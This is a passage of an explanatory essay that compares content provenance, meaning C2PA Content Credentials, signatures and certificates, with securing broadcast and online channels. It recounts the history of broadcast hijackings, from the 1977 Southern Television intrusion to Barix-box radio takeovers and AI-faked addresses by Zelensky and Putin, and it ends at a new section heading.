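# Securing the Channel or Marking the Content: Two Defences Against Synthetic Media

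## What is the difference between trusting the content and trusting the channel?

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or materially altered. They are now cheap to produce and hard to recognise by eye or ear, so companies, standards bodies and governments have responded with tools that help people judge where media came from. Some of these tools work on the content, by hiding a signal in an image or attaching a signed record to a file. Others protect the route by which content reaches people, such as a television station's link to its transmitter, a satellite feed, a website or a phone network. Protecting the route is the older concern, since intruders were breaking into broadcasts long before computers could imitate a newsreader.

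A viewer can be misled in two ways, which sometimes occur together. A fake clip may arrive through an outlet nobody has tampered with, or an intruder may have taken over an outlet the viewer has good reason to trust. Following one clip from start to finish helps show where each defence applies.

### The path of a clip

Suppose the clip shows a flooded high street. It may come from a camera, which is controlled by the person holding it and, less visibly, by the company that wrote its software. Or it may come from an AI generator. The model's developer decides what the model can produce and whether its output carries any mark, while the user decides what to ask for and what to do with the result. If the user runs a downloaded model at home, the developer lost most of that control when the model was released.

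Next, a journalist edits the clip, trimming it, correcting the colour and perhaps replacing a noisy soundtrack. The journalist controls the changes, and the maker of the editing software controls whether the file keeps any record of them. A publisher then takes the clip into its content management system, writes a headline and caption, and decides to run it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the main technical standard for signed media records, uses almost the same route as an example in its explainer, from photojournalist to editing application, photo editor, newsroom system and social media. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain, names three points where someone can attach such a record: at capture, during editing, and directly before publication.

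After the publisher, the path depends on the medium. In broadcasting, a studio-transmitter link carries the programme from the studio to a remote transmitter, which sends it to radios and television sets. The station is responsible for this part of the path, as a 2026 order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, makes explicit. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System*, the order requires broadcasters and cable operators that relay official warnings to secure their alert equipment, their studio-transmitter links and any remotely managed equipment that inserts material into their programmes.

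Online, the publisher's web server usually hands the clip to a content delivery network, a company whose computers keep copies close to viewers. Or the publisher uploads it to a platform, which recompresses it, may crop it, and decides who sees it and with what label. Finally, the maker of the app on the viewer's device decides whether to show any information about the clip's origin. A fake can reach the public in far fewer steps, because one person with a generator and an account can post it without an editor or publisher.

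### Two questions, and a third that neither settles

Content provenance is evidence of how someone made and changed a piece of media, which either travels with the file or can be recovered from it. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the purpose as helping people understand where a file came from, for example whether a person or generative AI made it. Channel integrity is assurance that what comes out of an outlet is what its rightful operator put in.

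Authenticating the content or the channel does not establish that the content is true. A photographer can stage a scene in front of a camera that records it faithfully, a legitimate broadcaster can be wrong or lie, and a valid signature can come from a careless source. C2PA's explainer acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true, accurate or factual. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), adds that how much a person should trust content with a valid record depends on how much they trust whoever signed it.

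A single label, "real" or "fake", is not enough for a newsroom, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*. A newsroom might receive a recompressed video that has passed through several accounts. Part of the scene may come from a camera and part from a generator, with a new soundtrack. The newsroom needs to know which parts someone altered, where this version came from, whether the people in it consented to its use, and what action the evidence justifies. Each question requires different evidence, and the video's appearance doesn't settle any of them. In some tests, people did little better than chance at telling real faces from those made by an older kind of image generator.

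The questions about making and sending have independent answers, so there are four combinations. Houston provides examples of two. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* reports that on 23 November 2025 intruders replaced the football commentary of the sports station KFNC with racist messages. Such an attack needs no AI, so the audio belongs under "recorded" unless someone shows that a model made it. *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) describes synthetic content that needs no break-in: AI fakes of Jimmy Kimmel, Jon Stewart and other late-night television hosts, spread on social media.

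| | Rightful channel | Hijacked channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded content** | KFNC airs its own football commentary | Intruders put offensive audio on KFNC in place of the game |
| **Synthetic content** | AI fakes of late-night hosts circulate on social media | Hypothetical: an intruder plays an AI-voiced evacuation order through a station's transmitter |

A channel is "rightful" here if its owner operates it, so a social media account that carries a network's name and logo but belongs to a stranger still counts, even though the name is deceptive. "Synthetic" does not mean dishonest, since a broadcaster may air an AI reconstruction of a flood and tell its audience so. The Kimmel fakes also had a precedent. In May 2023 someone posted on X a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon, presenting it as a real photograph. Cooke (2025) reports in *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends*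 that it caused a brief dip in the US stock market before the authorities debunked it.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Signed records and secure connections rest on the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, whether a text message or a two-hour film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Anyone who gets a file's hash from a source they trust can therefore check a copy of the file from a source they don't trust. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, so someone who alters the flood clip can compute a new hash of the altered version and send the two together.

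A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the signer's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. To check the signature, anyone else's software computes the hash of the file it received and tests that hash against *s* and the public key. If one bit of the file has changed, the hash differs and the test fails. The public key can be used to run the test but not, in practice, to produce a signature that passes it. A pass therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nothing in it has changed since.

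The remaining problem is knowing whose key it is. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the BBC. A certificate is a document that ties a public key to a name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that checks the applicant and then signs the certificate with its own key. Checking software carries a list of the authorities it accepts. Without such a list, a certificate doesn't prove identity. According to the NSA guidance, an early flaw in C2PA's standard let people sign media with certificates they had issued to themselves, and checking tools would treat them as trusted sources. C2PA now uses a list of known certificates and flags self-issued ones as untrusted.

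The last tool, revocation, deals with stolen keys. A thief who copies a publisher's private key can produce signatures that pass every mathematical test. The authority can respond by declaring the publisher's certificate invalid before its expiry date. This helps only if the checking software receives the notice, so Young and colleagues want the operators of checking sites to update their lists of trusted signers regularly as incidents come to light.

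### A signed file and an encrypted link

An engineer can use these tools to protect either an object, such as a file, or a connection. If a file is signed, its reader can check who signed it even after it has been passed along many times and stored for a year. A protected connection secures whatever is sent over it, signed or unsigned, but only until delivery.

The usual secure channel on the internet is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate and then a signature over the opening exchange, made with the matching private key. The signature shows that the server holds the key named in the certificate. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* lists what the connection should then provide: the browser knows which server it has reached, only the two ends can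 read the data, and nobody can change the data in transit without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network between the two ends. But they protect the data only in transit, so once the browser saves the flood clip to disk, nothing in the file shows that it travelled over a protected connection.

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who design internet protocols, uses email to explain the difference. An encrypted connection protects a message only while it moves, so the message is unprotected in the recipient's mailbox and in the temporary files of every mail server on the way. Each server also generally authenticates the neighbouring machine, not the person who wrote the message. If the sender signs and encrypts the message itself, the protection lasts until the recipient opens it, and the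 recipient can prove to a third party that the message is authentic.

A reader who loads the flood clip from a newspaper's website over TLS can be confident that it came from the newspaper's server. But if an intruder has already swapped the clip on that server, TLS delivers the intruder's version intact. If the newspaper had signed the original before storing it, the intruder's version would fail the signature check, unless the intruder also had the signing key.

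A signature covers only what the signer signed. Rescorla and Korver observe that the line between protecting an object and protecting a channel is partly a matter of perspective, since protecting a web page as an object would mean covering the page and everything embedded in it. A genuine, signed photograph of last year's flood can appear with a caption dating it to this morning, and its signature will still be valid.

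Channel integrity also involves more than encryption. *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) describes radio hijackings in which the attackers often seem to have accessed poorly secured equipment on the studio-transmitter link and reconfigured it to receive their audio instead of the station's. Encrypting the signal in transit does not help much once an attacker controls the equipment that receives it.

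### The end-to-end argument

Engineers have argued for decades about where in a system a check belongs. In the classic paper on the question, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, the M.I.T. computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. On its own, the system in the middle can at best supply a partial version, which may be worth having for performance.

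"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses moving a file from computer A to computer B without damage as its main example. A's disk may return bad data, the software on either machine may make a copying mistake, or the hardware may suffer a passing fault. The network may lose or alter packets, the small pieces in which it carries data, and either machine may crash halfway. An engineer could reinforce every step, but the paper favours one check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum, a short value that, like a hash, can be used to detect accidental damage. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two values differ, the machines try again. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the damaged or missing packets, so the application would still need the final check to catch the other faults.

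An incident at M.I.T. supports this. A network there verified a checksum on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the checksums did not protect data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes roughly once in every million bytes it passed on, and over time this damaged source files of an operating system, even though every hop passed its check. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

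The flood clip has many such resting places, including the newsroom's storage, the delivery network's copies and the platform's recompression system. Securing the connections between them does not protect the clip while it is stored or processed there. The argument therefore favours having the publisher sign the clip before sending it and the viewer's device check the signature on arrival. Saltzer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about encryption, because if the network does it, the user must trust the network with the keys, the data is exposed on arrival, and the application must still check that the message is authentic.

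"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls its argument "not an absolute rule", and checks along the way can still be useful. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred. A file of 100 packets then arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that relied only on a final check, and resent the whole file after each failure, would almost never finish sending the larger file. Some reliability along the path makes the final check practical by reducing the number of resends.

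The case for protecting the channel is stronger still in broadcasting, because a live audience can't request the transmission again. If every radio in Houston had been able to check a signature, listeners would have known that the abuse did not come from KFNC, but they would still have missed the game. In a real emergency, a station that an intruder has silenced or replaced can't inform its listeners, even if all of them notice the intrusion.

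The file-transfer analogy weakens in two other ways. Both ends of a file transfer want the same result, but with a deliberate fake the sender is the deceiver, so a perfect end-to-end check proves only that the viewer received exactly what the deceiver sent. A file transfer also aims at an identical copy, whereas editors and platforms routinely change media. A plain hash of the camera's original fails as soon as a platform recompresses the clip, even if the change is innocent. Jia and colleagues therefore measure a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the changes typical of the route.

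The largest gap is at the viewer's end. Saltzer and colleagues assumed an application that runs the check every time, but most viewers check nothing, and few have any reason to know that a check exists. Clark, one of Saltzer's co-authors, returned to the subject with Blumenthal in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011). They note that email gained optional checks of integrity and authenticity, but people seldom used them. They also point out that the true ends of a communication are people, and that computers are only their agents. A person who compares checksums from two machines cannot detect the corruption if one machine has corrupted the file but reports the checksum of the correct version. Similarly, a viewer can trust a badge on a phone screen only as far as they can trust the app that displays it.

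Their remedy is to place each function wherever the people communicating can rely on it being performed, which may be in the middle of the network rather than at its ends. Most people leave spam filtering to a mail provider, which sees far more mail than they do and filters it better. Platforms could check signed records for their users in the same way, and Young and colleagues recommend that they do so by default. The viewer then depends on the platform to check honestly and to keep intruders out of its systems, so the platform becomes another channel that needs protection. An ordinary FM car radio cannot check signatures, so its listener depends entirely on how well the station protects its equipment.

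## How have broadcasts been hijacked, and has AI changed it?

Broadcast hijacking means replacing a station's programme with someone else's without permission. In an early case, in October 1941, a German voice broke into a BBC music programme to tell listeners that Germany was paying Winston Churchill. Hijackers since then have aired supposed messages from outer space and war propaganda, among other things, but they have used only a few methods. In the best-known older cases, they sent a stronger radio signal than the station's own. More recently, many have logged in to equipment left open to the internet. The table lists the main cases by point of entry.

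| Case | Way in | Length | How it ended | Anyone caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Television, 1977 | Stronger signal near a relay's receiver | About 5½ minutes | Intruder stopped | No |
| HBO, 1986 | Stronger signal to the satellite | About 4½ minutes | Intruder gave up | Yes, an uplink engineer |
| WGN, Chicago, 1987 | Stronger signal into the studio-transmitter link | 17 to 30 seconds | Engineers changed frequency | No |
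| WTTW, Chicago, 1987 | Same | About 90 seconds | Intruders stopped | No |
| "Zombie" alerts, 2013 | Alert units with factory passwords | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |
| KIFT and others, 2016 | Internet audio boxes | About 90 minutes at KIFT | Engineers reset the boxes | None reported |
| WRIQ, Richmond, 2025 | Internet audio box on the backup feed | Not reported | Engineers returned to the main feed | None reported |
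| KFNC, Houston, 2025 | Internet audio box on the backup system | Under an hour | Staff shut off the feed | None reported |
| Iranian state channels, January 2026 | Satellite feed, method unknown | About 10 minutes | Not reported | None reported |
| Iranian state television, March 2026 | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported | None reported |
| Ukraine 24, 2022 | Website and on-screen ticker | Not reported | Channel disowned the message | No |
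| Russian radio, 2023 | Programme feeds, method unknown | Over half an hour on one network | Stations regained control | No |
| Set-top boxes in the UAE, 2023 | Unofficial streaming supplier | Not reported | Not reported | Microsoft blames an Iranian group |

### Sending a stronger signal

Broadcasters often send a programme by radio before the public receives it. A studio beams it to a tower by microwave, or an uplink station beams it to a satellite. Some transmitters pick up another transmitter's broadcast and retransmit it. Each hop ends at a receiver tuned to a known frequency. If two signals reach an FM receiver on the same frequency, it locks on to the stronger one and largely suppresses the other, which engineers call the capture effect.

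An intruder can therefore override a station's signal by transmitting from closer to the receiver. The power that reaches a receiver is proportional to P/d², where P is the transmitter's power and d its distance. With similar aerials, an intruder 1 km from the receiver can match a station 50 km away using 1/2,500 of its power. In practice the intruder needs more than that, because the receiving aerial usually points towards the legitimate source. The receivers in these cases could not check whose signal they were passing on.

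Most main transmitters in Britain took their programme from a landline, but Hannington, in southern England, rebroadcast what it picked up from a transmitter on the Isle of Wight, so a nearby transmitter could override it. On 26 November 1977, someone set up a small transmitter near Hannington's receiver. At 5:10 p.m., during a news summary on Southern Television, a buzz replaced the sound. A distorted voice then claimed to represent the "Ashtar Galactic Command" and told humanity to disarm. The picture carried on more or less as normal, and the sound came back after about five and a half minutes, once the speaker had finished.

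Southern Television learned of the intrusion only when viewers rang in. The police, the Post Office and the Independent Broadcasting Authority, which owned the transmitter, all investigated without finding the culprit. Southern told newspapers it had closed the loophole, while the Authority said it had no plans to change anything.

Reaching a satellite takes better equipment, and in the best-known case the intruder used his employer's. John MacDougall sold satellite dishes in Ocala, Florida. In January 1986 the film channel HBO began scrambling its satellite signal around the clock, so dish owners had to buy a decoder and a subscription, and his sales fell. He took a part-time job at a station that sent programmes up to satellites. While working alone there after midnight on 27 April, he pointed a 30-foot dish at the satellite carrying HBO and transmitted a test pattern with a complaint about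 HBO's price, signed "Captain Midnight".

HBO's technician raised the company's uplink power from 125 watts to 2,000. MacDougall raised his too, and they fought for control of the satellite for about 90 seconds, until the technician gave up for fear of damaging it. MacDougall then got scared and went home. HBO's scrambling didn't stop him because it only controlled who could watch the channel, not who could transmit to its satellite.

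Investigators found MacDougall largely through his equipment. Of about 2,000 licensed uplink transmitters in the United States, 580 had large enough antennas. Investigators ruled out those that were idle or busy with other programmes that night and looked for the machine that had generated the lettering, which cut the list to twelve and then to three. A man who had overheard him boasting at a payphone gave them MacDougall's number plate. MacDougall pleaded guilty, paid a $5,000 fine and served a year's probation, and Congress made satellite hijacking a felony.

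The first person convicted under the new law, Thomas Haynie, was also an uplink engineer. In September 1987 a religious message interrupted a film on the Playboy Channel, and investigators identified the makes of the transmitter and lettering machine from a recording. Haynie had been on duty that day at the Christian Broadcasting Network, and a jury convicted him in 1990. His employer maintained that the evidence was circumstantial.

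On 22 November 1987, intruders hijacked the broadcasts of two Chicago television stations and were never found. They beamed a stronger microwave signal at each station's tower than its studio did. At 9:14 p.m., a figure in a mask of Max Headroom, a fictional computer-generated television host, appeared during the sports report on WGN. Two hours later, the same figure appeared on WTTW during an episode of *Doctor Who*, this time with sound.

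Accounts differ on whether the WGN intrusion lasted 17 seconds, 25 seconds or about 30. The screen was black for about 15 seconds before the figure appeared, and the shorter times probably leave out some or all of that. WGN's engineers ended the intrusion by changing the frequency of their studio-transmitter link. When WTTW was hijacked, it had no engineer on duty at its transmitter, and its technicians at the studio tried and failed to intervene. The deadline for prosecuting anyone passed in 1992.

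American television's switch to digital transmission in 2009 made a repeat of the Chicago stunt almost impossible. FM radio stayed vulnerable for longer. In May 2006 someone apparently overpowered the link to the transmitter of WBAB, on Long Island, and played a song by the white supremacist singer Johnny Rebel for about 90 seconds. In November 2017 a pirate transmitter put half an hour of Islamic State propaganda on a station in Malmö, Sweden.

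### Logging in with the factory password

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) requires American broadcasters and cable operators to relay official warnings. Each station has a unit that receives alerts, some over the internet, and inserts them into the programme. On 11 February 2013 the unit at KRTV in Great Falls, Montana, interrupted a talk show with a false warning that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. Stations in Michigan, Wisconsin and New Mexico aired much the same message.

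The intruders had reached the units over the internet. Edward Czarnecki, an industry executive quoted in TV Technology's *EAS System Target of Undead Prank*, said the units had no firewall and still had their factory passwords. Duane Ryan of KENW, the New Mexico station, admitted in eWeek's *Zombie Attack Warnings Broadcast After Emergency Alert System Hack* that it had never changed the user name and password that came with its equipment. The messages went straight to air because staff normally had no way to interrupt an alert.

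The next day the FCC ordered stations to reset their passwords, put the units behind firewalls, and check the queue for more false alerts, since an intruder with one login could leave several. TV Technology's *CAP EAS hack attack* reproduces the advisory.

The number of stations is uncertain. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013) counts ten television stations in five states, while other accounts name four or five. MPR News' *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (2013) reports that other attempts in those days failed at stations that had updated their passwords, and that nobody had been arrested two days after the hoax. Later accounts name no culprit.

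Three years later somebody exploited the same weakness in a different kind of equipment. The Swiss company Barix makes small boxes that carry audio over the internet. A station can use a pair as a cheap studio-transmitter link. The box at the studio turns the programme into a stream, and the box at the tower turns it back into sound. Anyone who can log in to the tower box can point it at a different stream.

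On 5 April 2016, listeners to KIFT, a pop station in the Colorado mountains, heard an archived episode of a sexually explicit podcast about furries, people who enjoy animal characters with human traits. It lasted about 90 minutes, according to Nextgov's *Furball Erotica Replaces Regularly-Scheduled Programming on Radio Stations Nationwide* (2016). The podcast also aired on KXAX, a country station in Livingston, Texas, and reportedly on an unnamed Denver station and an unnamed national syndicator. Radio World put the overall disruption at several hours.

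The intruders found the boxes through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, then logged in and locked the owners out. Engineers had to do a hard reset to regain control, according to RadioInsight's *Who's Hijacking Station Signals*. The podcast may have run for so long because a box at a remote tower can be an hour's drive away. Engadget's *Hackers hijack radio stations to air a furry podcast* (2016) did not identify the intruders, and no later account does. Barix told its customers to set a 24-character password and keep the boxes off the open internet.

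Many stations did not follow that advice. RBR's *Barix Addresses A Long String Of Audio Feed Seizes* reports further hijacks in January 2017, when a Spanish-language station in Nashville and several low-power stations lost control of their boxes. Another round of hijacks hit small stations around Labor Day 2025. That November, more than nine years after the furry podcast, intruders used Barix boxes to take over two larger stations within four days, both of which had switched to backup equipment.

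WRIQ, in Richmond, Virginia, takes its programme from the public station WVTF in Roanoke over a main feed and a backup feed. A sensor switches to the backup when the main feed goes silent, and engineers have to switch back by hand. On 19 November the main feed went silent and the sensor worked as designed, putting on air an audio loop that an intruder had placed on the backup feed. WVTF's *Richmond Audio Hack* (2025) explains that nobody had intercepted the main feed. The station dates the intrusion to the afternoon and early evening and says that its engineers switched back quickly, but it doesn't say how long the intrusion lasted.

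On 23 November, KFNC in Houston was using backup equipment because a power outage the day before had damaged its transmission equipment. An intruder replaced its football commentary with a loop of fake alert tones, a racist country song and a promotion for some social media accounts. Staff shut off the feed and restored the game within the hour. WBAB's listeners heard the same Johnny Rebel song in 2006, but that intruder needed a transmitter to play it.

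Backup equipment is vulnerable because nobody listens to it until it goes on air. An intruder could have changed WRIQ's backup feed days before it aired without anyone noticing. Radio World's *FCC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks After Texas, Virginia Breaches* places the takeover after the switch to backup, but WVTF's account does not establish which came first.

KFNC's general manager attributed the attack to a vulnerability in the Barix equipment, while Venta (2025), in *ESPN 97.5 Houston Victim Of Barix Hack*, describes it as one of a long series of hijacks through default logins. Barix also blames unprotected boxes, and told users in an email that the internet is "a high-risk environment where unsecured devices are easy targets", according to Radio Ink's *Barix Breaks Silence on Radio Hijackings Linked to Its Devices*. Johannes Rietschel of Barix told Radio World that a shortage of technical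 staff and budget cuts at stations had contributed.

The Houston loop promoted an online artist's accounts. The artist has denied any involvement, and a hijacker can promote anyone's accounts without their help. The same artist's name appeared when someone hijacked the Indonesian channel Jak TV in June 2026.

Warnings alone did not end these attacks. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), the order that made passwords, updates and firewalls compulsory, lists an email to stations in April 2020 and public notices in August 2022 and November 2025, all urging the same basic steps, and reports that successful attacks continued into 2026.

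### State television by satellite

Hijackers of state television usually want to reach an audience that the government otherwise controls. In October 2022 a group called Adalat Ali broke into Iranian state television for 12 seconds and showed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, surrounded by computer-generated flames. In June 2025, during Iran's war with Israel, footage of women protesting against the compulsory headscarf appeared on state television, reportedly only for satellite viewers.

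Another hijacking was reported in January 2026, during a wave of protests in Iran. Antoniuk, citing multiple media reports in *Iranian state TV feed reportedly hijacked to air anti-regime messages*, writes that several provincial channels carried by the Badr satellite aired about ten minutes of protest footage and an appeal to demonstrators and the security forces by Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. The clips came from the London-based broadcaster Iran International, local media and Pahlavi's media team. Antoniuk's news service could not verify them independently. When she wrote, no group had been identified as responsible and the Iranian authorities had not commented.

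The evidence of an intrusion is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. Pahlavi's appeal was presumably genuine, since his own team published it, but nobody has publicly checked the statements of support that the broadcast attributed to international figures. No report suggests that any of the material was AI-generated.

On 1 March 2026 intruders replaced the programme on Iranian state television with videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. It remains unclear who they were, how they did it, how long the interruption lasted and whether the videos were authentic recordings.

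Governments have hijacked channels too. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel overloaded the satellite transmission of Hezbollah's channel, Al-Manar, to air its own propaganda. Private citizens who hijack a state's broadcasts can face long prison terms. After members of the Falun Gong religious movement broke into cable television in the Chinese city of Changchun in 2002, courts sentenced 15 people to up to 20 years.

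Cases like these suggest that a secure channel may not always serve its audience. The January broadcast came when Iran had almost completely shut down the internet and mobile phones for nearly two weeks. If the footage was genuine, viewers may have learned more from the intruders than from the rightful operator.

### Fake people on hijacked channels

Hijackers were airing synthetic pictures before generative AI existed. In June 2007 the Czech art group Ztohoven tampered with a camera in the Giant Mountains that supplied live views to a morning programme on Czech Television. Viewers saw a small nuclear explosion on the horizon, made with ordinary computer graphics. It looked authentic, and the only clue that it was fake was the group's web address. A hijacker could also start a war scare without pictures. In 1966 an 18-year-old in the Soviet city of Kaluga announced over the air that nuclear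 war had broken out with the United States.

AI made it much easier to put a particular person's face and voice on a hijacked channel. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, intruders broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They ran a false surrender message in its news ticker and put a video on its website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Most viewers probably saw the video on social media, where it spread quickly.

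It is well established that the channel was hacked and that the video was fake. The channel confirmed the break-in, and Zelensky published a denial the same day. The video was also poorly made. Zelensky's head was too large for his body, which barely moved, his voice was too deep, and Ukrainians noticed that the accent was wrong. The government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try something like this. Nobody has publicly identified the people who did it.

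On 5 June 2023, radio stations in Russian regions bordering Ukraine broadcast what sounded like an emergency address by President Vladimir Putin. The voice declared martial law and a general mobilisation, said that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border, and told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. The Kremlin confirmed the hack and that Putin had made no such speech. Mir, one of the affected networks, said it had lost control for a little over half an hour.

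It is less certain how the recording was made. The regional government in Belgorod called it a deepfake, the usual word for an AI imitation of a real person, and most press reports repeated the term. But a skilled impersonator, or an editor with many hours of Putin's real speeches, could also have produced a convincing radio address. Without a published analysis of the recording, AI is the likely but unconfirmed explanation. It is also unknown how the intruders got into the stations.

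In the third case, in December 2023, a group calling itself "For Humanity" interrupted the programmes of people in the United Arab Emirates who watched television through a particular set-top box. Viewers first saw a message in which the hackers said they had no choice but to hack. A newsreader the group had invented then introduced images that purported to show Palestinians killed and injured in Gaza.

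Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributes the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, the company's name for a group it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The report says the newsreader appeared to be AI-generated, and that this was the first Iranian operation Microsoft had detected in which AI was a key part of the message. It also says the disruption reached audiences in the Emirates, Britain and Canada. Microsoft can observe many attacks, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence for the attribution.

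Some of the affected viewers had been watching BBC News, but the reported weak point was an unofficial streaming supplier. Such suppliers collect many broadcasters' channels and resend them over the internet to boxes in customers' homes, often without the broadcasters' permission. An intruder who controls a supplier's servers can replace any channel on every box they serve. The attack did not involve the BBC's studios or transmitters, and the BBC could not secure the supplier's route because it did not operate it.

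### What AI added, and what it did not

AI has helped hijackers most clearly by making impersonation easier. The 1977 hoaxer distorted his voice and claimed to speak for aliens, and the Chicago intruders wore a rubber mask. With a voice generator and some public recordings, one person can now sound like a head of state, whose orders listeners have reason to act on. For Humanity used an AI-generated newsreader, so the group didn't need a presenter willing to show their face.

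AI could help an intruder by turning a script into a finished bulletin in minutes, which matters if they expect to lose the channel within the hour, and by producing the same bulletin in several languages. But no account of the three cases reports how long the material took to make, and none of the operations depended on translation. The Zelensky fake failed partly because of its accent. Tools have improved a lot since 2022, so its flaws are a poor guide to what an intruder could air today.

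AI played no documented part in getting the material on air. The intruders had to get into Ukraine 24's website and ticker, the radio stations' feeds for the Putin recording, and the streaming supplier's servers for the newsreader. The Houston loop included what Radio World called a synthesized voice promoting the social media accounts, but it imitated nobody, and ordinary text-to-speech software could have produced it decades ago. Impersonation adds little when the aim is only to be heard. Someone who only wants to impersonate a person may not need to hijack a station at all, as the fake Biden robocalls to New Hampshire voters in 2024 showed.

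Automation, which is not the same as AI, has helped intruders get in. In 2016 RadioInsight described what looked like a network of hijacked computers searching for exposed Barix boxes. KFNC's manager said in 2025 that a bot had been attacking the brand of equipment the station used. A simple program can try a factory password on every device a search engine lists, so intruders have not needed anything more sophisticated.

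That could change as stations improve their defences. AI tools that find and exploit software flaws would be more useful against a station that has changed its passwords but not updated its equipment. Coats (2026), in *FCC's Trusty Warns That AI Could Be Used to Target Towers*, reports a warning from Olivia Trusty, an FCC commissioner, that AI tools were mining the Commission's public filings to target communications infrastructure. An intruder could learn a good deal about a station from such filings before attacking. None of the hijacks described here has been traced to that kind of research, and AI is absent from the record mostly because the break-ins were so easy.

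Nobody appears to have measured how any of the three AI broadcasts affected their audiences. There are no surveys of how many people believed the Putin address or left home because of it, and Microsoft's list of countries does not show how many people were watching. For the older cases, the best evidence is telephone calls. Southern Television received hundreds in 1977, and police in Winchester took more than 50 emergency calls. The calls show how many people were worried or curious enough to ring, but not how many believed in the Galactic Command.

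Twomey and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real footage fake. That harm is measurable, but we can't tell from the tweets whether the Ukraine 24 video caused it, or how people who don't post on Twitter reacted.

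### The hijacks that nobody noticed

Most of these cases became known because the content was outrageous. WVTF acknowledged that listeners would not normally have noticed the switch to its backup feed, and that the offensive audio revealed the intrusion. Other stations in the 2025 attacks found out only when listeners reported strange tones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*. Some operators also keep intrusions quiet. Pirates broke into Soviet radio networks often enough in the 1970s and 1980s for the BBC to report on it, but the authorities did not acknowledge most incidents.

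The record therefore over-represents pranksters and protesters, who want an audience to notice them. An intruder who wanted to change one sentence in a news bulletin would try to sound like the station. Until recently that required a good mimic or recordings that happened to contain the right words, but a voice generator can now copy the station's newsreader. No case of this is known, but this kind of hijack is also the least likely to be discovered. Even a crude hijack can draw little attention at the right hour. A week before his protest, MacDougall briefly put a colour test pattern over HBO's signal in the middle of the night, and HBO did not investigate.

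## How do Content Credentials work, and where do they fail?

A Content Credential, technically called a manifest, is a signed record about a media file. C2PA's technical specification sets out how software makes and checks manifests. The version that outside researchers have studied most closely is 2.2, from May 2025, which makes a manifest in five steps.

### Making a manifest

Suppose a newspaper photographer photographs the flooded high street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera first writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. At least one must record how the file began, such as that the camera created it. Others can give the camera model, time and location, or include a thumbnail. An AI image generator would also record that it created the file, with a code meaning that a trained algorithm produced the media.

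The camera then ties these statements to the picture by hashing the file and storing the hash as another assertion. The manifest usually sits inside the image file, so the hash can't cover the whole file, because adding the hash would change it. The software therefore reserves space for the manifest, hashes the rest of the file and records the position of the reserved space, which C2PA calls an exclusion range.

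Next, the camera hashes every assertion, including the one that holds h, the picture's hash. It lists these hashes in a short document called the claim and signs the claim with its private key. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches h. If they also replace h, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

In the fourth step, the camera attaches its certificate chain, which consists of its own certificate, its issuer's, and those of any higher authorities, up to a root authority that checking software should already have on record. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to signing hardware and software.

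The last step is to record evidence that the camera's certificate was still good when it signed the picture. Certificates expire, and the camera's own clock is weak evidence of when it signed. A camera with an internet connection can send a hash of its signature to a time-stamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed record of when it received the hash. The camera should also get a dated report from its certificate authority on whether its certificate is still good, and attach it. Both the timestamp and the report go into a part of the manifest that the signature does not cover. This is hard to avoid for the timestamp, because the authority makes it from the finished signature. If the camera is offline, as it may well be in a flooded street, other software can add a timestamp later.

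### From the camera to the newspaper's website

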